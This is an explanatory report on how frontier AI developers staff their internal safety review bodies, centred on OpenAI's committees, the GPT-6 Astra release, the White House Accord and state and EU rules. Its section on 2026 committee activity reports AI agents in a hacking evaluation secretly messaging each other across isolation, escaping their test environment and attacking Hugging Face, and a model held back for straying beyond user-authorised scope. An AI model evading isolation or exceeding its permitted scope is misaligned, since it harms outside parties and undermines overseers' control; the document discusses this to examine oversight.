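# Outside members on frontier AI developers' internal safety review bodies

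## What are internal safety review bodies, and who counts as an outside member?

A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains AI models at or near the most capable level of the day. These companies test their models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into well-defended computer systems. A safety review body is a standing group inside the developer that reads the test results, judges the model's risks, and approves, blocks or advises on training and release. Because the company that judges whether a release is safe also stands to profit from it, people ask whether some members of the body should come from outside the company.

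### One release, step by step

OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 is a convenient example because the company published its rules for release decisions and a partial account of this one. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains the rules, which set two danger thresholds, High and Critical, for each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI systems that speed up AI research.

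Staff first run automated tests on every model the rules cover. Where they need more evidence, they add slower work such as attacks by human experts. They then put the results in a Capabilities Report. On 7 August, after a few days of results on Astra, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity. Critical means, roughly, that a model can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human guidance.

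OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes further testing. Astra got a perfect score on an existing benchmark of exploit-writing. Because the flaws in that benchmark might have appeared in the model's training data, staff built a second one from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. In expert-led trials, Astra also broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying machine. OpenAI concluded that the model had reached Critical.

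The test results go to a management-level body, meaning a safety review body of employees that reports to executives. At OpenAI this is the Safety Advisory Group, which *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes as a team of "internal safety leaders". The group judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. If it has, staff write a second document, the Safeguards Report, which sets out the ways severe harm could occur, the protections against it and how well they work. The group can then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the protections too weak and propose better ones.

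But the group only makes recommendations. The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. Leadership can also decide without the group's involvement.

A board committee sits above the executives. It is a group of company directors whom the full board has assigned to oversee safety. OpenAI's committee can demand reports and review decisions, and the full board can reverse those decisions. OpenAI says that the committee and the full board can also delay a release until the company has dealt with their safety concerns.

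On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra was its first Critical model and that the model's protections were good enough for release. It released Astra two days later, with what OpenAI's *Safety overview* describes as significantly strengthened protections against harmful cyber actions. OpenAI did not name a review body or report a vote in the announcement, so readers have to infer from the rulebook who reviewed what.

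Later the same month, however, OpenAI held back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The company's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within the scope its users had authorised, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

### What a sign-off claims

A sign-off is a review body's recorded approval of a training run, a release or a risk assessment. Where the body only advises, as at OpenAI, its recommendation is the closest equivalent to a sign-off, and the executive makes the binding decision.

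The published conclusion for Astra was that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". That phrase combines a claim about what the model can do, a claim about how well the protections hold, and a judgement that the remaining risk is acceptable. The first two are empirical, though hard to establish. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on a model's abilities, since people keep finding better ways to draw them out after release. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that try to trick the model into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Further layers of monitoring back up those refusals. Tests can't settle whether all of these protections together are enough, and somebody has to decide how much risk other people should bear.

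OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The company's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, has a far lower threshold. It includes the risk that a model contributes materially to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of property damage in a single incident. Approval therefore means something different under each framework. Under the second, OpenAI also commits to recording why it finds the remaining risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that reasoning.

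Companies in aviation and nuclear power go further by preparing safety cases, which OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes as "comprehensive, structured, evidence-based arguments about risk". OpenAI argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). It treats the full safety case as an aspiration, because each new level of ability brings behaviour that is hard to foresee.

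### Why outsiders cannot check it

A hospital, ministry or ordinary user who wanted to verify the claim about Astra would have access only to the finished product, with its protections switched on. OpenAI's staff find out what a model can do by testing a version that almost never refuses, which the company has obvious reasons not to share. The evidence can also be dangerous. A working attack on a hardened browser is the best proof that a model can write one, but anyone who reads it can use it. OpenAI therefore reserves the right to redact or summarise what it publishes, to protect both safety and its intellectual property, and readers cannot easily tell which reason explains a given redaction.

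OpenAI has published a history of its models' perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next stretch of text. The values came from the company's internal code and third parties cannot verify them, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

In Astra's case, outsiders also could not see exactly what standard the safeguards had to meet. In the April 2025 rules, OpenAI had not yet written a standard for safeguards at the Critical level. It promised to halt further development of such a model until it had specified one, and expected to update the rules before any model reached that level. By 18 August 2026 the company was rewriting the rules (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). In its September announcement, OpenAI described in general terms what safeguards for a Critical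 model must do and said it believed Astra's were sufficient. The company may well have had a detailed internal standard by then, but outsiders had to trust it on both how strict the standard was and whether Astra had met it.

A clean record after a release doesn't prove much either. If a release carries a one in a hundred chance of catastrophe, the following year will usually look the same as if the chance had been one in a million. Customers of a lift manufacturer can rely on decades of accident statistics, but nobody has such statistics for a model that is three weeks old.

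Governments are somewhat better placed, since they can hire experts and pass laws, but they too depend on what the developer shows them or is legally required to hand over. External evaluators, which are outside organisations that test models or check controls and report but have no vote, see more. In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to give four of them access to unreleased versions of models, source code and training data, among other things, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI may ask any of the four to redact confidential information, according to terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi.

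Everyone else has to fall back on a cruder question, namely who made the judgement and what they stood to gain from it.

### Four meanings of "outside"

OpenAI calls its board committee "independent". Developers and their critics both use the word freely, and it can mean several things. People who want outsiders on a review body usually want someone who is not employed by the company and whose income does not depend on its success. Often they also want someone who does not share the assumptions of AI researchers and was not chosen by the executives under review. A person can have any one of these properties without the others.

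Existing terms only partly describe outside members. An outside member is any member who is not an employee or executive of the developer, which is a minimal requirement. An independent member also has no financial, career or family tie likely to sway a decision, as judged by a stated test. Without a stated test, "independent" is just the company's opinion of its own choice. US research rules use the term "unaffiliated member" for someone with no other connection to the institution. This can be stricter than independence, because a company director with no shares might pass a test of independence but would still be connected to the company through the directorship. A lay member comes from outside the profession or technical field under review. None of these definitions covers who chose the member, so a company could let its chief executive select every outside member and still use most of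 the terms correctly.

Five kinds of candidate show how the properties separate.

| Candidate | Not employed by the company? | Not financially dependent on it? | Not from the technical field? | Not chosen by management? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-executive director who holds shares | Yes | No, if the holding is large | Varies | Varies |
| Former employee | Yes | Only if no equity remains | Usually no | Varies |
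| Academic with a company grant | Yes | No | No | Varies |
| Retired judge | Yes | Yes, fees aside | Yes | Varies |
| Government official on secondment | Yes | Yes, if the state pays | Varies | Yes, if the state chooses |

A non-executive director sits on the board but has no management job. If she holds shares, delaying a release may cost her money. A catastrophe could also wipe out her shares, which gives her some reason to prevent one, but she can lose no more than the value of her holding, and most of the harm from a severe accident would fall on people who own no shares. A few hundred dollars' worth of shares would sway hardly anyone, while a stake that makes up most of a person's wealth plausibly would, so whoever writes the test of independence has to set a figure somewhere in between.

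The former employee may be the most useful of the five, because he knows how the staff produce the reports and where the weak spots tend to be. But he may still own stock, and he may be friends with the people whose work he reviews. Or he may have left angry and be biased against the company. A test of independence could require him to sell his shares and wait some years before joining, but the field moves so fast that his knowledge would become outdated.

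The academic can depend on the company even though her university pays her salary. The company's grant pays for doctoral students and computing time, and early access to its models may matter to her research as much as the money does. She is also one of the few people who could read a Capabilities Report and notice that a test was badly designed.

Even a retired judge, who seems like an ideal outside member, can have his independence compromised by how he is chosen and paid. He comes from well outside the field, has spent a career listening to experts disagree, and has no next job to protect. But the chief executive may have picked him, perhaps from a longer list and perhaps because he seemed agreeable, and a generous fee for serving can make him financially dependent on the developer.

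In a secondment, an official works inside the developer for a fixed period while the government remains their employer. If the government also selects and pays the official, the developer has little influence over them unless they hope to work there afterwards. InfoCom reports that OpenAI sees a growing state interest in the development of the most powerful systems, which OpenAI links to national security and competitiveness. Even an official who is independent of the developer is not neutral about a release if their ministry wants the model soon.

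A member can be independent but not lay, such as a professor of computer security who has never taken money from the industry, or lay but not independent, such as a retired judge whose daughter is a vice-president at the developer. Whether a body needs independent or lay members more depends on which part of a sign-off people doubt. The professor can challenge the claim that the protections work. The judge is at no disadvantage in deciding how much risk the public should accept, but his daughter's job gives people a reason to discount his answer.

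A seat does not guarantee an outside member any influence over the body's decisions, but two kinds of procedural rule can affect how much they have. A quorum rule sets how many members, or which kinds of member, must attend for a decision to be valid. A consent rule makes a decision valid only if a stated number of outside members vote for it.

A membership rule for a safety review body needs to specify who sits on the body, who must be present when it makes decisions, who appoints and removes its members, and who pays them.

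## Who sits on frontier developers' safety bodies today?

At OpenAI, employees sit on the body that advises on releases, and directors sit on the committee that can stop a release. Parts of this arrangement are in public legal documents because OpenAI needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to object to its October 2025 restructuring.

### The Safety Advisory Group

The Safety Advisory Group advises on releases and can propose changes to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*. The framework doesn't name the group's members or explain who selects them. It refers readers to an appendix of the *Preparedness Framework* for more detail on release decisions.

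Outsiders can advise the group. OpenAI "may solicit" independent expert opinions to help it assess a release, but it doesn't have to, and the group can reject the advice of these experts, who have no vote. The same goes for Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, the four external evaluators in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign run by lawyers from two advocacy organizations that opposed OpenAI's restructuring, found that the group's job of judging thresholds and safeguards is in the *Preparedness Framework* but not in the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI can be penalized for breaching under California law. OpenAI could therefore probably shrink the group's role without breaking the rules that the state can enforce. OpenAI responds that the two frameworks together describe its practices, and that the older *Preparedness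 Framework* deliberately goes further than the law requires.

### How the chief executive left the board committee

OpenAI (2024) announced its board's Safety and Security Committee on 28 May 2024. The directors on it were initially Bret Taylor as chair, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and the chief executive, Sam Altman. The committee had 90 days to make recommendations to the full board. According to CIO Dive, the chief scientist and the heads of preparedness, alignment science and security also served. Employees, including Altman, therefore outnumbered the three directors from outside management, and several of the employees were reviewing safety work they ran themselves.

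Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general, joined in June. Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, joined in August, when Altman was still a member. OpenAI presented Kolter as a technical director for its governance.

In September 2024 the board rebuilt the committee with directors only. Kolter became chair, D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman stayed, and Altman and the other employees left. The board set out the committee's powers in a written consent dated 15 September. OpenAI has not published the consent, and Not For Private Gain has asked it to. Any quorum rule, minimum size or ban on employee members would most likely be in that document, so outsiders can't tell whether the committee has any of these.

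### Kolter's place on two boards

OpenAI has two boards, one for the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and one for OpenAI Group PBC, the company that builds and sells the models. A PBC, or public benefit corporation, is a for-profit company that must also pursue a stated mission. The Foundation controls the company. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, it appoints all of the company's directors and can replace them at any time.

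When OpenAI restructured, every Foundation director except Kolter also joined the company board, an overlap OpenAI wanted "to avoid fragmented governance". Kolter is a full member of the Foundation board but attends the company board as a non-voting observer. He can hear the commercial case for a release without owing a duty to the company's shareholders. But he cannot vote against the release there, so any power he has over it comes through the committee.

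Under the memorandum of understanding that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025), Kolter, as the committee's chair, may attend all meetings of the company board and its committees. He also receives everything regularly shared with that board, and any other safety and security information it receives. But the clause entitles him only to what the board gets. If executives didn't tell the board that a security control had failed, the clause wouldn't require them to tell Kolter.

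Placing the committee in the nonprofit also doesn't entirely remove financial incentives. When the restructuring closed, the Foundation held 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion, and a right to more shares if the price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. OpenAI expects that this could make the Foundation the largest long-term beneficiary of its success. A long delay to a profitable model could leave the Foundation with less to spend, which gives its directors a motive to avoid such delays, though a weaker one than personal shareholdings would. The states tried to address this by limiting what directors may consider.

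### What the California and Delaware commitments require

Directors of a public benefit corporation normally balance the interests of shareholders against the mission and the people the company affects. Under clause 8 of the California memorandum, the company's directors must instead consider only the mission on safety and security issues, not shareholders' financial interests "or any other interest". The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. The clause also covers members of the Safety and Security Committee. Delaware secured the same duty, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

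Suppose a three-month delay would cost the company $5 billion. A director who votes against the delay for that reason breaches the duty. But OpenAI has argued that broad release is itself one of the better ways to make AI safe, according to the L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). A director who sincerely believes this can vote for nearly any release on mission grounds. The duty rules out a bad reason for a decision, and it probably helps most when directors don't already share the company's view of what benefits humanity.

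The definition of a safety issue also matters. In its *November update*, from 2025, the campaign Not For Private Gain welcomed the duty as a "critical foundational requirement" and interpreted the term as including everything the committee's members do in that role. That interpretation covers any issue that reaches the committee, but leaves open who decides whether, say, a new training method or a military contract should go there. A year later, the campaign was still asking OpenAI to publish its definition and to reveal whether the committee had reviewed the company's contract with the Pentagon.

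The committee has broad powers on paper. Clause 11 lets it require protective measures, up to halting a release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The committee therefore doesn't have to accept the Safety Advisory Group's conclusion that a model has passed. Under Clause 9, the Foundation and the company are to enter a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.

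If a release needs the committee's approval, a committee that hasn't met or finished reading blocks it, but if the committee only has the power to halt releases, the release goes ahead unless members act in time. The memorandum contains language for both an approval right and a power to halt, and the contract that would show how they fit together is not public. InfoCom, relaying a TechCrunch report, described the committee as having the final say on releases such as Astra, whereas the *Preparedness Framework* gives the final decision to the chief executive. Both can be true if the chief executive decides and the committee can overrule him, but OpenAI hasn't updated the framework since the restructuring to include the powers that the states negotiated.

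The rules on membership are much less detailed. The committee's chair must sit on the Foundation board and stay off the company board. Within a year of the restructuring, at least one other Foundation director also had to be off the company board. That second director does not have to join the committee, and the memorandum does not bar employees from serving on it. Altman, as a Foundation director, could return to the committee without breaching the memorandum, unless the unpublished consent forbids it. OpenAI must notify California before materially changing the committee's authority, but the memorandum does not require notice of changes to its membership.

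Clause 15 requires a majority of the company board to be independent directors, who cannot be employees or managers or have any relationship or interest that could compromise their judgement. The company board itself decides who qualifies. In July 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed David Vélez, who runs the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the bank BNY, to both boards. The campaign Not For Private Gain pointed out that both banks are large enough customers for OpenAI to feature them on its website. The campaign rated the company "potentially noncompliant" on independence, but conceded that it passes a narrow test because Altman is the only director with a management job. Being a customer seems to me a weaker tie than owning shares, though a bank that has built its systems around OpenAI's models would presumably not want the next one delayed.

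### Paul Christiano's appointment

On 9 September 2026 the Foundation filled the second Foundation-only seat with Paul Christiano, a researcher who works on keeping advanced AI under human control. OpenAI's deadline for filling the seat was late October. According to the OpenAI Foundation, Christiano joined its board and the Safety and Security Committee, and he is a non-voting observer on the company board, like Kolter.

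The wording of California's clause leaves a minor doubt about whether Christiano's appointment satisfies it. The clause refers to "at least one current NFP director", NFP being the nonprofit, which could mean that someone already on the board in 2025 had to give up a company seat, and Christiano was a newcomer. OpenAI's description of its plan, in which a second director would "transition" to the Foundation board alone, fits that reading. His appointment clearly satisfies Delaware's version, which the state's Department of Justice describes as at least two Foundation directors who don't serve on the company board.

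Critics accepted that OpenAI had complied but objected that compliance required so little. Not For Private Gain published its September review before the appointment and listed the commitment as "to be determined", so the announcement made that part of its criticism out of date. *OpenAI Report Card*, which graded the company a year after the agreement, concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent". Nine of the Foundation board's 11 directors also sit on the company board.

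The split on the committee matters more for safety decisions than the split on the full board. The Foundation's announcement names only Kolter and Christiano as committee members. If D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman are all still on the committee, the three members who also serve on the company board could outvote the other two under a simple majority rule.

Christiano is an outside member and an expert in AI alignment. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, helped develop the standard method of training models on human feedback, and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. He therefore knows how the company's researchers think, but he left long enough ago that few of the people whose work he reviews are likely to be former close colleagues. He also does not seem inclined to reassure anyone about AI risk. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*,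 Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three, stressing that these were subjective estimates. He added that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

He also works for the government as a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US agency that evaluates frontier models. According to a note at the foot of the OpenAI Foundation's announcement, he will recuse himself from "all OpenAI-related matters as well as all model evaluations". The recusal applies only to his government work and prevents him from judging OpenAI or its competitors for the government while he oversees OpenAI. As a result, the agency can't use one of its more experienced evaluators for the work he knows best.

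Christiano wrote that joining OpenAI was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of its safety practices, and that the world should judge all developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

### What the committee did in 2026

The best evidence that the committee uses its powers is Kolter's May 2026 testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. Not For Private Gain quotes him as saying that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models". He said that on many other occasions, its requests for more data before a final review had led to release delays. He also said that nobody had pushed back.

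Kolter gave this account in court, and it shows that the committee doesn't approve models automatically. But he was describing his own committee, and the campaign could find no account of which models it delayed, for how long or why. Executives may not have pushed back because they respect the committee, or because it has only asked for things they were willing to give. Kolter testified four months before the Astra release, so neither of the two formal delays can have been the decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra.

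The committee's oversight faced a harder challenge in July 2026, when some of OpenAI's agents (copies of a model working through tasks on their own) escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of unreleased models at the time. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack.

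According to Not For Private Gain's reconstruction, OpenAI staff had several chances to stop the attack. A team noticed agents using an improvised message board as early as May. On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server, which the company patched before restarting the cyber evaluations three days later. OpenAI then took about a week to realise that its own models were behind the attack, and only did so after Hugging Face had disclosed it.

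Every one of those decisions concerned testing, while the models were still in the laboratory, so a power to halt releases would not have helped. The approval right might have, since clause 9 of the memorandum covers model development as well as deployment. But someone would have had to tell the committee about the warning signs and treat the decision to resume testing as one that needed its approval. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the committee knew of the earlier escapes. OpenAI said the committee would oversee the investigation afterwards.

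The company paused some of its training and testing in August, when Astra approached the Critical level in cybersecurity, and restarted its largest training run on 28 August. Not For Private Gain counts the pause in OpenAI's favour but doesn't describe the committee's part in it. The head of safety systems, an employee, gave the public explanation for holding back GPT-6.1 Astra in September, which leaves open whether the committee demanded the delay, agreed to it or heard about it later. According to InfoCom, Kolter had not commented publicly on the summer's incidents as of 11 September.

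The committee may also lack the people to do more. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company, though such staff may exist. Under clause 13, the company must provide the Foundation with the employees and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge, and the Foundation board decides if they disagree. But borrowed employees still depend on the company for their careers. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in the same trial that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". That is an odd description of a body whose committee can overrule the company on safety, but he was answering a question about research staff and may not have meant to describe oversight.

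On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI under its laws on unfair business practices and public nuisance, naming both the Foundation and the company as defendants. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the Hugging Face attack was foreseeable because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment "without proper oversight". The company's spokesperson replied that the suit singles OpenAI out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and pointed to the independent reports and stronger safeguards that followed the attack, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has ruled on the allegations. If the case reaches the exchange of evidence, it could reveal what the committee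 knew and when.

### OpenAI's bodies compared

The table covers the Safety Advisory Group, the committee and related boards, including the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the subsidiary responsible for OpenAI's compliance with the European Union's code of practice.

| Body | Level | Members | Outside members required or merely present | Published quorum | Power over release | Who appoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
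| Safety Advisory Group | Management | Employees; the *Frontier Governance Framework* gives no names | Neither; outside experts may advise | None in the *Frontier Governance Framework* | Recommends | Not stated in the *Frontier Governance Framework* |
| Safety and Security Committee | Committee of the Foundation board | Kolter (chair) and Christiano; D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman as of September 2024 | Present; the memorandum requires only that the chair stay off the company board | None in the memorandum; the consent setting its powers is unpublished | Can require safeguards or halt a release | Foundation board |
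| Foundation board | Nonprofit parent | 11 directors, including Altman | Present; two directors must stay off the company board | None in the memorandum | Can reverse release decisions | Not stated in the memorandum |
| OpenAI Group board | Company | Nine directors, all of whom also sit on the Foundation board | Required: a majority must be independent, as judged by the board itself | None in the memorandum | Subject to the committee's approval right on safety | Foundation board |
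| OpenAI Ireland Limited board | Subsidiary | Not stated in the *Frontier Governance Framework* | Not stated | None in the *Frontier Governance Framework* | Oversees risk for EU purposes | Not stated |

### Earlier arrangements at Google DeepMind and Anthropic

Google DeepMind and Anthropic often revise their safety rules, so terms from 2023 to 2025 may no longer be in force, though they show how each company approached the problem.

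Google DeepMind relied on internal councils. Under the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model that reached an early-warning threshold triggered a response plan, which went to bodies such as the AGI Safety Council or the Responsibility and Safety Council for approval. The framework did not reserve seats for outsiders on either council.

In September 2023, Anthropic described its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of five outside trustees with no financial stake in the company. The trustees hold a special class of shares that lets them elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors, and eventually a majority. They serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Christiano, one of the first five, stepped down in 2024 to join the government's AI Safety Institute.

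Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out what protections a model needs as its abilities grow. Under the October 2024 version, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer, a staff member who oversees the policy, decided whether a model's protections were good enough. They shared their decision with the board and the trust before going ahead. A trustee who thought a release reckless could object, or help replace directors over the following months, but had no vote to stop the release. OpenAI's committee, by contrast, can halt a release but does not choose the company's directors.

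## Does any law or agreement require outside members?

OpenAI's commitments to California and Delaware don't bind other developers. The closest thing to an industry-wide rule is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's official term for AI.) Each company promised to have an "independent committee of the board of directors" oversee its safety controls, but the accord is voluntary and doesn't define "independent". California's and New York's laws on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice call for developers to describe or organise their internal governance, but don't reserve seats for outsiders.

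### The four layers of the accord

The idea for the accord came from a state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping, where Meta's Mark Zuckerberg sat next to the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson. Zuckerberg sent a draft to other executives before they met Trump the following week, according to Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*. Nvidia's chief executive and administration officials helped shape the text, but the companies largely wrote their own commitments. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the White House lunch where the others agreed to the accord, but neither company signed.

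The accord contains four "layers of controls and audits", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The first layer is internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. These controls must also ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that this wording followed disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI about models that had reached beyond their test environments.

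In the second layer, an internal team checks that the controls work and that somebody fixes any faults. In the third, an "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses the controls. The fourth is the board committee, which receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of checkers, and must "ensure any issues identified are remediated".

Because the accord covers training as well as deployment, the committee's job extends to incidents like July's attack on Hugging Face. If the accord had been in force then, the committee could have expected a report on the early warning signs. But the accord sets no deadline for reports and doesn't say how serious a problem must be before the committee hears of it. Staff who saw no need to stop the evaluation might have waited until the next scheduled meeting to report the signs.

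### What "independent committee" leaves open

In the fourth layer, "independent" describes the committee. It could mean that every member passes a test of independence, that most do, or only that the committee is separate from the managers it oversees. Stock exchanges have tests for independent directors, but the accord doesn't adopt one, and Anthropic and OpenAI were not listed companies when they signed.

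The accord limits the committee to directors. A retired judge or a professor of computer security could advise it, but would have to join the company's board to get a vote. The accord sets no minimum number of members, and Delaware company law, which governs both Anthropic and OpenAI's company, allows a board to form a committee of one director. The accord also has no quorum rule, so a company could appoint four independent directors and let two of them decide.

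It also doesn't cover who chooses the members. Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta, so any director on Meta's committee would hold the seat with his consent, even if they had few other ties to the company. At OpenAI, the obvious choice is the existing Safety and Security Committee, but it belongs to the nonprofit's board, and it is unclear whether the accord means that board or the company's. If OpenAI may use that committee, the fourth layer changes little there.

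The committee's power over releases is just as uncertain. If an auditor reports a week before launch that a model's safeguards fail in one case out of ten, the committee has to ensure that the company fixes the problem, but the accord doesn't specify whether the company must fix it before the launch. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, the accord doesn't prescribe what a committee must do when an auditor finds a serious problem, and companies don't have to publish the audit reports. The public might therefore learn only that a committee exists and that the company is satisfied with its own controls.

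### The December timetable

On 15 October 2026, Trump's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, adopted a charter that gave it 120 days to settle how the government should handle AI. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs the task force, and he and the national cyber director lead a working group on the accord. The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first official meeting, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

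On 3 December, members of the task force met representatives of the six signatories and set deadlines, CNA (2026) reported. SpaceX attended in place of xAI, which it now owns. The companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. They also had until then to announce a process for putting the internal controls in place, and until 31 January 2027 to adopt minimum standards for those controls.

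The promise about the committee is weaker. According to the White House, each company "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet by 31 January 2027 to review its compliance with the accord. A committee could review compliance by confirming that the company has a team and an auditor, without examining any models. CNA did not name a committee or committee member at any of the six companies.

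The timetable also lets a company hire its auditor a month before the committee has to meet, so executives can choose the firm that will check their work. The committee could choose the auditor itself if it met early, but the timetable doesn't require this.

### What the state laws and the EU code require

Most of the duties in California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, apply to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model using more than a set amount of computing power. These developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, including their "internal governance practices" and their use of third parties to assess those risks. A developer with only employees on its review body can comply by describing that body accurately.

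SB 53 requires large developers to let staff report dangers anonymously and to share those reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. This gives non-executive directors a source of information other than the briefings executives prepare for them.

The law also requires developers to follow the frameworks they publish, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. If a company's framework said that no release could go ahead without the votes of two independent members, California could penalise the company for a release that lacked those votes. The state can therefore already enforce a membership rule, but only if the company has adopted it voluntarily. The risk of penalties gives companies a reason to promise little about membership.

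New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version legislators passed in June 2025 required developers to designate senior personnel responsible for compliance. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that brought the act closer to SB 53. A designated employee gives regulators a useful contact after an accident, but works for the developer and so is not an outside member.

California's SB 813, in the version that state senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, would have the attorney general license private organisations to certify AI models. Developers that chose certification would gain some protection in lawsuits over injuries. The certifying organisation would have to be independent of the AI industry, but the bill did not require this of the developer's own review body.

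The EU's *Code of Practice* (2025) for general-purpose AI is more specific about company structure. Signing it is voluntary, but it gives developers a recognised way to show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act. Under its safety chapter, a developer can meet its duty to allocate responsibility for risk by giving oversight to a board committee or another "suitable independent body", such as a council. The developer must also put an executive who does not run research or product development in charge of monitoring risk.

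The code refers to the board "in its supervisory function", a phrase that has different effects in different countries. German law bars a company's managers from its supervisory board, so none of them would sit on a committee of that board. An American board usually includes the chief executive, and the code doesn't bar that person from the committee.

Microsoft and Amazon signed the EU code but not the White House Accord, while Meta signed the accord but refused to sign the code. The table compares what developers are expected to do under each text.

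| Text | Named officer? | Disclosure of governance? | Outside audit or evaluation? | Outside members? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord (voluntary) | No, an internal team | No | Yes | An "independent" board committee, undefined |
| SB 53 (law) | No | Yes, in a published framework | Must describe its use of third parties | No |
| RAISE Act (law) | Senior personnel, in the June 2025 version | Yes, in a published safety document | No | No |
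| SB 813 (bill, as introduced) | No | No | Optional certification | No |
| EU code (voluntary) | An executive outside research and product development | To the EU's AI Office | Yes, with exceptions | A board committee or "independent body", undefined |

### Should the law decide who sits on the committee?

Opponents of detailed AI laws often argue that the technology changes too fast for such laws, but this argument is much weaker for rules about committee membership than for technical rules. The commentary on Mondaq applies it to technical rules, suggesting that a duty to have effective controls and independent tests may stay useful longer than instructions for building a model. A ban on chief executives sitting on safety committees would have made as much sense in 2023 as in 2026, and new models are unlikely to change that.

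Differences between the companies are a better reason for flexibility. A law requiring independent directors on a board committee would not have affected Google DeepMind's internal councils or the two employees who made the decision under Anthropic's 2024 policy. A single rule for all of these companies could easily put outsiders on a body that doesn't make the decision.

Suitable experts are also scarce. If each of the six signatories needed three, they would need 18 people who can follow a Capabilities Report and who neither own shares in the company nor recently worked there. Some of the best candidates already work for governments or external evaluators, which would lose some of their help, as the US government did when Paul Christiano joined OpenAI's board. A strict law could leave companies with independent members who can't tell when a test is badly designed. Lay members are easier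 to find, but they would depend on others for the technical part of the review.

A voluntary agreement can also take effect faster than a law. The accord went from a dinner conversation to a signed document in about a week, while the RAISE Act takes effect a year and a half after legislators first passed it. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, saw the accord as an attempt to balance regulation with room for innovation, including in safety, according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*.

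OpenAI removed its chief executive from its safety committee without any law requiring it, so a company can correct a poor arrangement voluntarily. But it can also bring the arrangement back if no rule forbids it.

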